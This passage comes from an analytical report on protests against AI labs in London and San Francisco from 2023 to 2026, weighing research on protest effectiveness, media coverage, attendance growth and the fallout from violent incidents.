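Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, reached a similar view in its 2022 review of a wider range of evidence. It had strong confidence that protests can achieve their aims in North America and Western Europe, and medium confidence that they can shift votes by 2 to 5%. It had low confidence that they can change policy or policymakers' beliefs, which are the changes most AI protesters want from governments.

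### What happens to companies

A lab's executives are not elected, so a protest has to influence them through customers, investors, staff or regulators. The most direct way is to cost the company money. In 1960, black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat at lunch counters that served only white customers. A Woolworth's manager reported that the sit-ins had cost his store about $200,000 and halved its profits that year. The city's stores eventually agreed to serve everyone. Most protests reduce sales far less than this, but they can still worry investors.

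Share prices are one place to look for that worry. The New York Times reported 342 protests between 1962 and 1990 against American companies whose daily share prices are on record. To estimate the effect of each one, economists use an event study, which compares a share's movement around the event with the movement they would have expected. They work out from the previous 239 days how closely the share usually follows the market, and calculate for each day around the protest:

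abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. The total reaction is the sum of the abnormal returns from 20 trading days before the protest to five days after. The period starts early because organisers often announce a protest in advance.

Share prices fell by an average of 1.03% more than expected over this period. But in 68 cases, the company had other important news at about the same time, such as an earnings announcement or layoffs. Without those cases, the average fall is 0.4%. Over just the day before the protest and the day itself, the average fall is about 0.3%, whether or not those cases are included. The fall is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

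Share prices fell by about a further 0.1 points for each paragraph of coverage in the New York Times, but neither the size of the crowd nor an accompanying boycott made a detectable difference. Compared with other protests, those over workers' complaints led to falls roughly 4 points larger, and those over consumers' complaints to falls roughly 5.5 points larger. Share prices fell less at companies that the newspaper had written about often in the previous year, perhaps because investors already knew most of what the protesters were saying.

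These comparisons don't prove that coverage causes the falls in share price, since reporters probably write more about serious grievances, which would worry investors anyway. In 1991, for example, Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain, dismissed its gay and lesbian employees. Activists organised protests and a boycott, and in January the company's share price fell 26% below the expected level. Investors were reacting to the dismissals as well as the protests.

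Concessions are a separate outcome from a lower share price. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, examined why some companies give in to boycotts, and argued that a boycott threatens both a company's money and its reputation, mostly through the media. Summaries of the study give different figures for how often companies conceded. King's profile at the Scholars Strategy Network gives 25%, while NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes a university summary giving 53 of 144, or 37%. Either figure is too high for boycotts in general, because King counted only boycotts reported in major newspapers.

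According to the profile, companies were most likely to concede if their reputation had already declined and they were getting a lot of bad press. Boycotts can hurt a company even if its customers keep buying. In a related analysis of 133 boycotts between 1990 and 2005, described by the Kellogg School of Management, the target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued.

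Other campaigns against American companies in the 1990s and early 2000s fit this pattern. Wide-ranging protests helped activists when the target was highly visible and when government action or press scrutiny added pressure. But companies may since have learned to ignore protests. In 2017 King told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that so many companies were now targets that a company might do better to "wait it out", since a boycott could be out of the news the next day.

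### Do disruptive protests backfire?

If media coverage matters more than turnout, a small group has good reason to stage dramatic protests. Blockades by the group Stop AI follow this logic, but they may also make the public dislike the protesters.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, on how extreme protest actions affect public support. Participants read about protests by movements including animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion groups. Some protests were moderate, while others involved actions such as blocking a highway or damaging property. Participants supported a movement less when its actions were more extreme. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of its cause, largely regardless of their politics. They saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connection with the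 protesters and identified with them less. The dilemma is that these actions can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

A German experiment isolated the effect of blocking a road on support for protesters' actions. In *Worth the Risk*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave each of 1,698 people one of three versions of an invented news report about climate activists near the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists demonstrated in a park, blocked the street next to it, or blocked the street and were attacked by a driver. Average support, on a scale from 1 to 11, was 8.0 for the demonstration, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack.

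Support for the activists' demands, feelings about other climate groups and likelihood of voting for each of the main parties were the same in all three groups. Joly and colleagues conclude that a blockade is unlikely to win over undecided people or to lose those who already agree with the demands. The study's volunteers were more male and more left-wing than Germans in general, and one report may have been too little to change opinions formed by years of news coverage. Of those who read about the demonstration in the park, 23% wrongly remembered a blockade.

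Extreme protests may increase concern about an issue while reducing support for the protesters. Nylund and colleagues found this for climate protests in 2025, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). They plan to test whether it matters if the public thinks the target deserves to be targeted. If it does, blockading a lab could work better than blockading a road, since the drivers have done nothing to provoke the protesters.

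Violent protest is riskier. Omar Wasow (2020) used the rainfall method to study violent protests in the United States in the 1960s and estimated that they cut the Democratic share of the white vote by about 5.6 points. The estimate has a large margin of error, but it comes from a real election and is in the same direction as the experimental results.

The best-known evidence in favour of disruption comes from Britain. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a group that opposes new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

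A movement's radical groups can increase support for its moderate ones, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. The usual explanation is that a group that writes to its MP looks more reasonable next to one that blocks a motorway. The effect can also be negative if people blame the whole movement for what its radicals do. Experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found a positive effect, although Willer and Feinberg had earlier found that extreme actions reduce support for the groups that use them.

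These results are compatible because the studies measured support for different things. A blockade can make people dislike the blockaders and view a moderate group more favorably without changing their opinion of the demand. For AI protests, that would mean Stop AI losing support while PauseAI gained it. But Joly and colleagues looked for such a gain for Fridays for Future, a moderate climate group, and found none, so it can't be counted on.

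Critics point out that before-and-after surveys have no comparison group. The annual United Nations climate summit was taking place in Egypt during the M25 protests, and news about it could have increased support for any environmental group. Being interviewed twice about the same subject may also change people's answers. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes these explanations somewhat less likely, but doesn't rule them out. People who followed the news closely that month would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit.

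The experiments have the opposite weakness. In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a page of notes on the six experiments, James Ozden objects that everyone in an experiment reads about the protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about a radical action than about a moderate one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a peaceful march raises support by 2 points among the 1% of the public who hear about it, and a blockade raises it by half a point among the 20% who do. The blockade has a quarter of the effect on each person who hears about it but raises overall support five times as much, by 0.1 points instead of 0.02.

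This argument works only if the blockade's effect on each person is positive. If it lowers support by half a point, wider coverage makes the damage worse. Joly and colleagues compared a blockade with a demonstration rather than with no protest, so their experiment cannot show whether a blockade raises or lowers support.

### What carries over to a march on an AI lab

The estimates of votes per protester don't apply to protests at AI labs, because voters don't decide whether Anthropic trains its next model. Two hundred marchers are about 0.025% of San Francisco's population of roughly 800,000. At 12 points of vote share for each 1% of the population, they would shift a local election by about 0.3 points. The rainfall method doesn't apply either, because it compares places that had different weather on the day of a protest, and everyone on a march from Anthropic to OpenAI has the same weather.

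The finding that rallies help to build a movement is more useful, because it doesn't depend on an election. People who met at Tea Party rallies went on to organise, donate and protest again, and a small march can bring people together in the same way. The effect per person might be even stronger for a new movement whose members have few other ways to meet, though the rainfall studies only covered protests that were part of huge national events.

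In the research on companies, the number of protesters made no detectable difference to share prices, which is encouraging for small protests. But the New York Times had covered all 342 protests in the research, and it never covers most small marches. AI labs also get so much coverage that investors are unlikely to learn anything new from a march. Labour and consumer complaints worried investors most, and a complaint about human extinction is neither.

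Share prices also could not have reflected most of the protests so far. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, on the same day as Stop AI's blockade, so there were no earlier prices to compare with. Google DeepMind is a small part of a much larger listed company.

### The European campaign against GM crops

The closest precedent for the pause campaign is European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s. Like AI, GM crops were a new and potentially very profitable technology that powerful companies wanted to sell quickly, and no disaster had shown them to be dangerous. Campaigners had been raising doubts since the 1980s, but most of the public hardly knew what the technology was.

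Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and in June 1999 five of them refused to accept any new approvals. This halted new GM crops in the EU for several years. In 2018, European farmers grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

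The protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's offices, and others undressed at the World Food Summit, but no demonstration seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people. This case is the strongest historical reason to think a few hundred people could have an effect.

But other events also helped turn people against GM food. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, which badly damaged trust in official assurances about food. GM crops reached Europe the same year, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Any of these could have had that effect without protests. The campaigners had spent years preparing arguments for such a moment, so they may have determined how the public interpreted these events. Nobody has shown how much of the change was due to the campaigners.

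Campaigners against GM food had allies among farmers, consumer groups and churches, and Green parties were in several governments. GM food offered shoppers little except a slightly lower price, so they lost almost nothing by giving it up. Supermarkets were an easy target because they could switch suppliers and stay in business. The nearest equivalents for AI are the companies that buy access to the models, and many of their employees would miss the models.

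The campaign against GM crops is also one of the famous victories that inflate initial estimates of a protest's chance of success, and it succeeded only regionally. A European country could keep GM maize out of its own fields even though American farmers went on planting it. But a pause at OpenAI would not stop anyone else from training a more powerful model, so the San Francisco marchers ask every lab to make the same promise.

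## How much press coverage did the protests get, and what did it say?

Investors, legislators and most of the public know about a protest at an AI lab only from press reports, so coverage is the first result to look for, and many other results depend on it. Researchers measure the volume and framing of coverage separately. Volume is the number of articles and the size of their audience. Framing is what an article presents as the issue, such as the marchers' argument or their odd behaviour.

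A group can get a lot of press coverage without most people learning what it wants. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, surveyed 250 British people in July 2023 about Just Stop Oil, which had disrupted the M25. Of these, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people (7%) could say with reasonable accuracy what it wanted, which was an end to new oil and gas projects.

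### Counting the articles

A count that other people can repeat takes four steps:

1. Choose the dates and search terms before looking at the results.
2. Remove reposts, press releases and machine-written summaries.
3. Keep the articles whose writers did some reporting of their own.
4. Divide by the number of articles about AI that the same outlets published on the same days.

Careless choices at any step can change the result several-fold. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 major English-language news organisations for "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" and got 48,201 articles from January 2022 to September 2024. Many mentioned AI only in passing or matched because they were about Air India. Piper and Pearman had a language model name three central topics for each article and kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of them.

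Copied articles can also inflate counts of press coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 921,057 links to articles containing AI keywords from six countries. It then checked each site against a list of established news sources to remove aggregators and press-release services, which left 178,172 links. Reputable newspapers reprint a lot too. *Media coverage of climate activist groups in Germany* (Dablander, Wimmer and Haslbeck, 2025) found that one newspaper's website had run 1,006 articles from a news agency and 285 of its own, so it analysed the agency's articles separately.

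The fourth step divides protest coverage by all AI coverage so that protests in busy and quiet weeks for AI news can be compared. In March 2026, for example, the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, and the White House released a plan for national AI law the day before the San Francisco march. When editors want AI stories, they will run more about protests too.

### The march of 21 March 2026, as an illustration

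The numbers below illustrate the method. A proper count would need a full news archive.

Suppose the window runs from 20 March, the eve of the march, to 30 March. A search for the name Stop the AI Race, or for the labs and the protest, finds at least thirteen web pages, and seven of them should go:

- *Stop the AI Race Rally Targets Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) is a rewrite of a notice on the local news site SFist. It carries the date 10 April, which is outside the window, yet it announces the march for "this Saturday".
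- *AI Panic Hits Silicon Valley* (2026) is a blogger's version of a report by the news site Decrypt, with the demand changed to an "immediate halt".
- *Nearly 200 Protesters Demand AI Development Pause in San Francisco* (2026) cites the television station ABC7 but gives a crowd of about 200, where ABC7's reporter, Campbell, had written "dozens".
- crypto.jobs' *AI Development Protests Hit San Francisco Tech Corridor* (2026) reads like a machine summary.
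- Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* (2026) is another rewrite, and puts the march on the wrong day.
- Asubonteng (2026), in *Residents in San Francisco Protest Against the Frontier AI Race*, wrote for an advocacy organisation, which added its own complaint about the carbon emissions of data centres.
- Mudgal (2026), in *Hundreds of protesters march to OpenAI & Anthropic offices in US*, condensed an article by the Indian broadcaster Republic World into a few sentences.

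Copying distorts a count as well as inflating it. Campbell saw "dozens" of protesters outside Anthropic. Republic World (2026), which interviewed nobody, also wrote "dozens", and Mudgal changed this to "hundreds". All three figures probably come from one reporter, so treating them as separate estimates would exaggerate the disagreement about crowd size.

The six remaining articles are from SFist (2026), Campbell, Republic World, exchange4media, the American technology site Futurism, and Tech Newsday (*AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, 2026). Only Campbell's includes reporting from the march. SFist wrote its article the day before the march, using the organisers' event page, and exchange4media relied largely on Michaël Trazzi's posts on X. Futurism took its account of the march from other outlets and added an interview with Guido Reichstadter from his hunger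 strike six months earlier.

Coverage of the march amounts to thirteen pages, six news articles or one piece of original reporting, depending on what is counted. The count of six articles is a minimum because it leaves out coverage by Decrypt and the Indian site Firstpost.

Nobody has published a count of all AI news for those eleven days, so the last step needs a stand-in. The links that Allaham and colleagues kept work out at about 172 a day, or roughly 1,900 in eleven days:

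six articles: 6 ÷ 1,900 ≈ 0.3%

original reporting only: 1 ÷ 1,900 ≈ 0.05%

But not every article containing an AI keyword is about AI. If about 19% were, as in Piper and Pearman's search, only some 350 of the 1,900 would count, and the six articles would be 1.7% of AI coverage. The march's share can therefore range from 0.05% to 1.7%, depending only on the definitions used. All three figures are probably too high, because the daily average comes from 2022 to 2024 and AI coverage has grown since.

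Even a precise share would not show how much coverage the protest caused. Campbell's headline mentioned the White House plan, and both of the outsiders she quoted talked about federal policy. The station might have run a story about AI that weekend anyway and used the march for pictures. Repeating the count on dates without a protest would show how often AI stories run anyway.

### Which protests reached a wider audience

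Most of the protests got only local news coverage. The hunger strikes and the London march got wider coverage, as did two other events with very few participants.

| Event | People taking part | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Three men fasting | The San Francisco Standard covered both cities; Futurism interviewed Reichstadter |
| Subpoena to Sam Altman on stage, November 2025 | One person | National headlines |
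| London march, 28 February 2026 | About 300 at the peak | A full report in Transformer; a sentence in Platformer, an American newsletter |
| Protest over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 3 March 2026 | About three dozen | A long report in Platformer |
| San Francisco march, 21 March 2026 | Fewer than 200 | Local television; rewrites in India and elsewhere |
| San Francisco march, 11 July 2026 | 100 to 400 | Mainly a local photographer's report and a marcher's own account |
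| Dreamforce rally, 17 September 2026 | About two dozen | Local television |
| OpenAI rally, 20 October 2026 | About two dozen | Local public radio |
| Anthropic blockade, 19 November 2026 | Just over 100 | Local reporters, who covered the arrests |

The subpoena was a by-product of Stop AI's legal troubles. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, describes how a member of the group's defence team served it on Altman while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr.

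The size of the protests explains little of this pattern. One man with a subpoena got national coverage, while the July march, which may have been the largest in San Francisco, got little. Novelty explains the pattern better, since nobody had fasted outside an AI lab before or handed a chief executive a subpoena in front of an audience. Danger could explain the coverage of the hunger strikes, but not of the subpoena or the London march, which was peaceful and legal.

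Other explanations fit as well. A fast lasts for weeks, which gives reporters more chances to cover it than a march that ends in an afternoon. The protest over the Pentagon contract was small and conventional, but it happened in the middle of a national story, in the city where Platformer is based. Altman and Kerr were already famous. Nine events are too few to show which of at least five possible explanations matters most. If a second hunger strike got as much attention as the first, danger or duration would be a better explanation than novelty, but novelty would be the better one if reporters ignored it.

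Climate protests offer a much larger sample. Extinction Rebellion's march in London in April 2023, "The Big One", drew between 100 and 1,000 times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil more that month because of its small, disruptive actions. Trials also increased coverage of Just Stop Oil, with mentions rising in July 2024, when judges sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison. In Germany, 85% of the articles that Dablander and colleagues studied were about Last Generation, which blocked roads, and 15% were about Fridays for Future, although its marches had once drawn millions.

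This seems to favour blockades, but *The power of protest in the media* (Scheuch, Ortiz and Shreedhar, 2024) found that legal protests got more coverage than illegal ones, and more favourable coverage, in conservative and other newspapers alike. The study compared individual climate protests using seven months of British coverage, from before and after Extinction Rebellion announced in January 2023 that it would stop disrupting the public. Protests aimed at industry got more coverage than those aimed at anyone else. Conservative newspapers were more hostile and less accurate than other newspapers.

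The two results may be compatible. Berglund and colleagues counted how often newspapers mentioned a group, and a group that acts every week will collect mentions even if each action gets only a few. Scheuch and colleagues compared types of action, which is more relevant to the San Francisco marchers because they have to choose between a legal march and a blockade on a given day. Their results suggest that a legal march on a company is a good way to get coverage, and to get favorable coverage. But their finding about industry can't explain why some AI protests did better than others, because nearly all of them targeted companies.

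### What the reporters wrote

Researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for the press's habit of reporting the spectacle, the disruption and officials' reactions while leaving out what the protesters are arguing for. This makes the protesters look like a nuisance instead of people with a case.

Press coverage can become less informative about a protest group's demands over time, as happened with Just Stop Oil. In April 2022, when the group was new, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned it stated its demand clearly. In June 2023 only two of 34 did, even though the Guardian was one of the more sympathetic newspapers. Across the press, the share of articles quoting an activist roughly halved between those two months. The Daily Mail used words such as "clowns", "fanatic" or "zealots" in 31% of its articles about the group.

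Legal protest only partly protects against this. Among German articles that mentioned disruption, 86% of those about Fridays for Future dealt mainly with the activists' reasons, compared with 14% of those about Last Generation. Fridays for Future holds only legal protests, yet 9% of all articles about it portrayed it as violent. On several measures, coverage varied more by newspaper than by group.

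To check a handful of articles about AI protests for the same pattern, it is enough to ask whether the reporter stated the demand correctly, quoted an outside expert and got a reply from the lab, and whether the article mocked the protesters. The table covers five of the articles about the 21 March march, plus Platformer's report on the earlier protest at OpenAI. The correct demand for the march is the conditional pause, as worded on Stop The AI Race's event page.

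| Article | Demand correct? | Outside expert? | Lab's reply? | Mockery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFist | Yes, quoted exactly | No | No | No, but sceptical |
| Campbell | Yes | Yes, but on federal policy | No | No |
| Republic World | Yes | No | No | No |
| exchange4media | Yes, with an explanation | No | No | No |
| Futurism | No: "a complete stop" | No | No | No |
| Platformer | No single demand to state | Only a professor who was protesting | OpenAI did not respond | Gently |

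Coverage of the march doesn't fit the protest paradigm well. Four of the five articles got the demand right, and none made fun of the marchers. But SFist and exchange4media took their wording more or less directly from the organisers, so their accuracy partly reflects how clear the event page was. Tech Newsday had the same information and still garbled it, writing that labs should halt "unless all leading labs agree to pause simultaneously", which gets the condition backwards. Futurism's mistake matters because a reader who thinks the marchers want one company to stop completely will judge them by a far more drastic demand than the one they made.

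The weakness of these articles is that almost nobody in them disagrees with the marchers or examines the proposal. Campbell's expert, Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University, compared the White House plan with the legal protection that social media companies enjoy but said nothing about a pause. SFist came closest, pointing out that the promise would also depend on Chinese companies, which it said "seems impossible". No article about the march includes a reply from a lab or says that one declined to comment. The reporters may not have asked. If they had, even a refusal would have publicly put the question of a pause to a lab, which was one of the march's main aims.

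Platformer's article is the hardest to classify. Its reporter went to OpenAI wondering if the crowd would be Luddites or hippies, and found that most of the people interviewed used AI regularly. The article pokes fun at a retired teacher who pointed to a picture of a humanoid robot as the kind of thing he feared, without realising that it was an AI-generated joke. It also lets the protesters explain themselves at length, and corrects a common exaggeration about how much water data centres use. The reporter's main criticism was that the protesters' politics were "all over the place". Coding that remark as mockery would be a mistake, because it fairly describes a crowd whose worries included surveillance, billionaires, electricity and human extinction.

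Many people see only an article's headline and summary, which tend to leave out what the protesters demanded. The headline and summary of Hunter's July report give the size of the crowd and the route. The summary of Torrez's report on the Dreamforce rally describes the protesters as expressing "their disapproval of artificial intelligence" but doesn't mention that they wanted a pause.

Six articles and one coder aren't enough to establish a pattern. Dablander and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 18 questions about each article, then compared its answers with those of three people on 60 articles. A serious study of AI protests would need a similar check, as well as a baseline for tone. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, against 13 to 15% in the other regions they studied. But 41% of North American articles on other subjects were also negative,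 so a negative American report about a protest may only reflect the general tone of American news.

### How violence changed the coverage

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several of the company's San Francisco offices and "murder people". According to Goldman, Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

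On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, about an hour later outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair.

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had, however, posted on both groups' public forums. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages in two years, none containing an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would. It also said it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter from the group in 2025.

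The coverage changed subject immediately after the attack. In March, reporters had written about what the marchers wanted. Goldman's article, published five days after the attack, was about whether the groups bore any responsibility for it. It gives PauseAI's aim in a phrase and doesn't mention that Stop AI wants a ban on AGI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, flew to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but when she landed she was asked about the attack. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared".

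But coverage differed even within Fortune. A day later, Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, noted that people online were blaming "AI doomers" and that Moreno-Gama had a manifesto warning of human extinction, but she placed the attack within much broader public anger about jobs, data centres and harm to chatbot users. Goldman identified the man behind the November threat as a co-founder of Stop AI, while Nolan called him only "a man" and didn't mention the group. However, the picture above Nolan's article shows an AI protest, and the headline describes anti-AI feeling as "starting to turn violent".

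Before the attack, news reports on Stop AI members' arrests for peaceful lawbreaking could still cover the group's argument. KQED's report on one arrest before the group's trial quotes Kirchner at length on why nobody can prove that an AI smarter than people will stay safe. Coverage of the attack, which involved violence against a person, left very little room for that argument.

There are some signs that the change was temporary. Neither the headline nor the summary of Hunter's July report or Torrez's September one mentions the attack. Research on Germany also found effects that faded. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. It used coverage of Fridays for Future to estimate how articles would have portrayed the group without its radical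 rival, Last Generation. When Last Generation had been in the news more over the previous 30 days, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than this estimate. Comments also became more favourable at left-leaning outlets, but less favourable at right-leaning ones. The study did not find these patterns over longer periods.

A radical group's publicity can help a moderate group with some readers and hurt it with others, for about a month. But this evidence covers road blockades and vandalism, which are much less serious than a firebomb at someone's home.

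### Does activism taint AI safety?

The attack intensified an older argument among people who worry about AI. Some share PauseAI's aims but think its marches and slogans make AI safety look like activism that many people distrust, which puts off people a researcher could have persuaded. PauseAI's defenders reply that the public mostly judges protesters by their cause, and that every article makes it easier for people with influence to discuss the risk openly.

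Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers", even if nobody calls for violence, and that the November threat had been a warning. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, answered that it is easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can push people at the margins towards violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent protest gives people "something other than violence to do".

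They disagree about what Moreno-Gama would have done if the groups had not existed, which the public facts cannot settle. His question on Stop AI's forum is consistent with both accounts. He may have found the idea of imminent extinction there, or he may have arrived with it and left because the group wouldn't tolerate talk of violence. He could also have found the idea elsewhere. Nolan points out that the labs' own executives have spent years warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

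There is better evidence on whether an unpopular group damages its cause. Only 16% of the British public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil in 2023, yet 82% agreed that climate change was an important issue, and concern about it barely changed during the campaign. The harm came through the government, whose ministers called the Labour Party "the political wing of Just Stop Oil" and used the group to help justify new oil and gas licences. Between May and July 2023, public opinion moved against banning new licences, mostly among Conservative voters, but it had moved back by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's message, rather than the protests, caused the initial shift.

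The AI labs' allies could use the attack on Altman in the same way, against people who had nothing to do with it. Opinions about AI may also be easier to change than opinions about climate change, since most British people had made up their minds about the climate long before Just Stop Oil appeared. But AI was already unpopular before the attack. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 26% of American voters viewed it positively and 46% negatively. A later fall in support for the labs' critics would therefore be easier to attribute to the violence than continued dislike of AI would be to the protests.

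## Did the protests bring in new activists?

Judging by the Tea Party rallies, small AI protests probably have a better chance of recruiting activists than of achieving anything else. PauseAI UK makes the boldest claim about recruitment. It wrote after the London march of February 2026 that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months. Michaël Trazzi, who wants the group to keep its funding, publicly questioned that figure, and the group's director, Joseph Miller, replied.

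### How fast have the London protests grown?

The calculation needs only two counts and the time between them:

doubling time = months between the counts ÷ log₂(later count ÷ earlier count)

About 20 people came to the group's protest in November 2023, and about 300 came to the march in February 2026, 27 months later. That is a 15-fold increase, or 3.9 doublings (log₂ 15), so attendance doubled every 6.9 months on average.

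Trazzi objected that PauseAI UK had itself estimated half of the 300 came with Pull the Plug, which leaves about 150 people for PauseAI and a slower doubling time. A marcher commenting on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a first-time protester's account of the day, guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one.

| Who counts as a PauseAI protester in February 2026 | Number | Doubling time since November 2023 |
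|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the march | 300 | 6.9 months |
| Half of the march | 150 | 9.3 months |
| A quarter of the march | 75 | 14.2 months |

Miller replied that 150 was too low, because many people had come for both groups and more had signed up through PauseAI than through Pull the Plug. He also said that nobody should take seven months as a precise figure. He thought it mattered more that the protests were growing at an increasing rate.

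Registration figures give him some support. According to Trazzi, more than 100 people registered for PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind in June 2025, and about 75 turned up. For February 2026, 227 people registered with PauseAI. If 150 of them came, the attendance rate was 66%, a little below June's. If only 75 came, it was 33%, which would be surprisingly low, so the three-to-one guess is probably wrong. Registrations also rose from about 100 to 227 in eight months, doubling about every seven months, not counting people who used Pull the Plug's separate sign-up page.

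But one can calculate a doubling time from any two counts, whether or not the growth between them was steady. Trazzi put the group's attendance at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150. He gave no dates, but the numbers are probably for November 2023, May 2024, June 2025 and February 2026. If so, attendance was flat for six months, doubled over the next 13, and then almost quadrupled in eight. This looks more like a long stagnation followed by a jump than like steady growth.

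Even this depends on the June 2025 turnout, which Trazzi had put at about 75 in the same comment. With 75 instead of 40, attendance doubled about every seven months before that protest and in eight months after it, which is close to what PauseAI UK claims and makes the growth look steady rather than sudden. Transformer's recollection of "a few dozen" favours 40.

The choice of endpoints affects the doubling time just as much. Miller told the Westminster Extra, a local newspaper, that only he and a fellow campaigner, Alistair Stewart, came to the group's first protest in 2023 (Foot 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Starting from those two people gives more than seven doublings in under three years, or one in less than five months. The final crowd size is equally uncertain: the first-time protester estimated 300 marchers in February 2026 but thought anything from 200 to 500 was plausible.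 With the original starting point, that range moves the doubling time from 8.1 months at 200 marchers to 5.8 months at 500. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, put the crowd at the opening rally at only 100.

The group has also overstated how regular the growth was. In its press release for the February 2026 march, PauseAI (2026) quoted Miller as saying that "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last". But the February 2025 protest was unusually small. Miller told Trazzi that he had been busy and had put far less work into it, and that attendance always follows the work put into organising. This explanation is sensible, but it weakens the claim. Miller was running the group largely alone a year before the 2026 march, and by the time of the march he had a deputy director and several committed volunteers. Part of the growth in turnout may therefore come from organisers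 putting in more hours.

### The march of November 2026

PauseAI UK said in advance that it wanted its next big protest to be at least twice the size of the February march, which is a better test than a curve drawn afterwards. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS, reported that about 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November 2026. If the February crowd of 300 had doubled every seven months, about 710 people would have marched.

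PauseAI UK organised this march without Pull the Plug, so Trazzi's objection to the February figure doesn't apply. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion drew hundreds to their own march to Downing Street two weeks later, on 5 December. It also reports that about 1,000 people joined PauseAI's march. Neither article explains how anyone arrived at that number, and both may have taken it from the organisers. Still, the real figure would have to be less than a third of the reported one to fall below February's.

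The larger problem is that AI was in the news all autumn for reasons unrelated to any protest. The November march also went to the prime minister's residence, not a lab, so it is at most indirect evidence that protests outside labs recruit people.

### San Francisco's crowds rose and fell

PauseAI US described attendance at its San Francisco protests as roughly constant, at 25 to 40 people. Stop the AI Race drew larger crowds, with perhaps 200 people in March 2026 and between 100 and 400 in July, but only about two dozen came to its rally outside the Dreamforce conference in September. The formula that gives a doubling every seven months in London would give a halving every two months in San Francisco if applied to the March and September figures. Neither rate is credible, because a handful of events organised for different purposes don't form a trend.

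The marches in March and July were on Saturdays, while the September rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work. The timing can't fully explain the difference in turnout, because more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic on 19 November, also a Thursday. But that protest was tied to the company's stock market debut, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) covered the two together.

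The September rally is the strongest counterexample to the idea that alarm about AI is enough to draw large crowds. Only two dozen people came, although worry about AI had seldom been so high. About a week earlier, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned with a warning that AI could soon wipe out humanity.

### Who came, and why?

Nobody has published a survey of the marchers. The evidence about them comes from reporters' interviews and a few participants' written accounts of the day, and the people who spoke or wrote are likely to be more committed and talkative than the rest.

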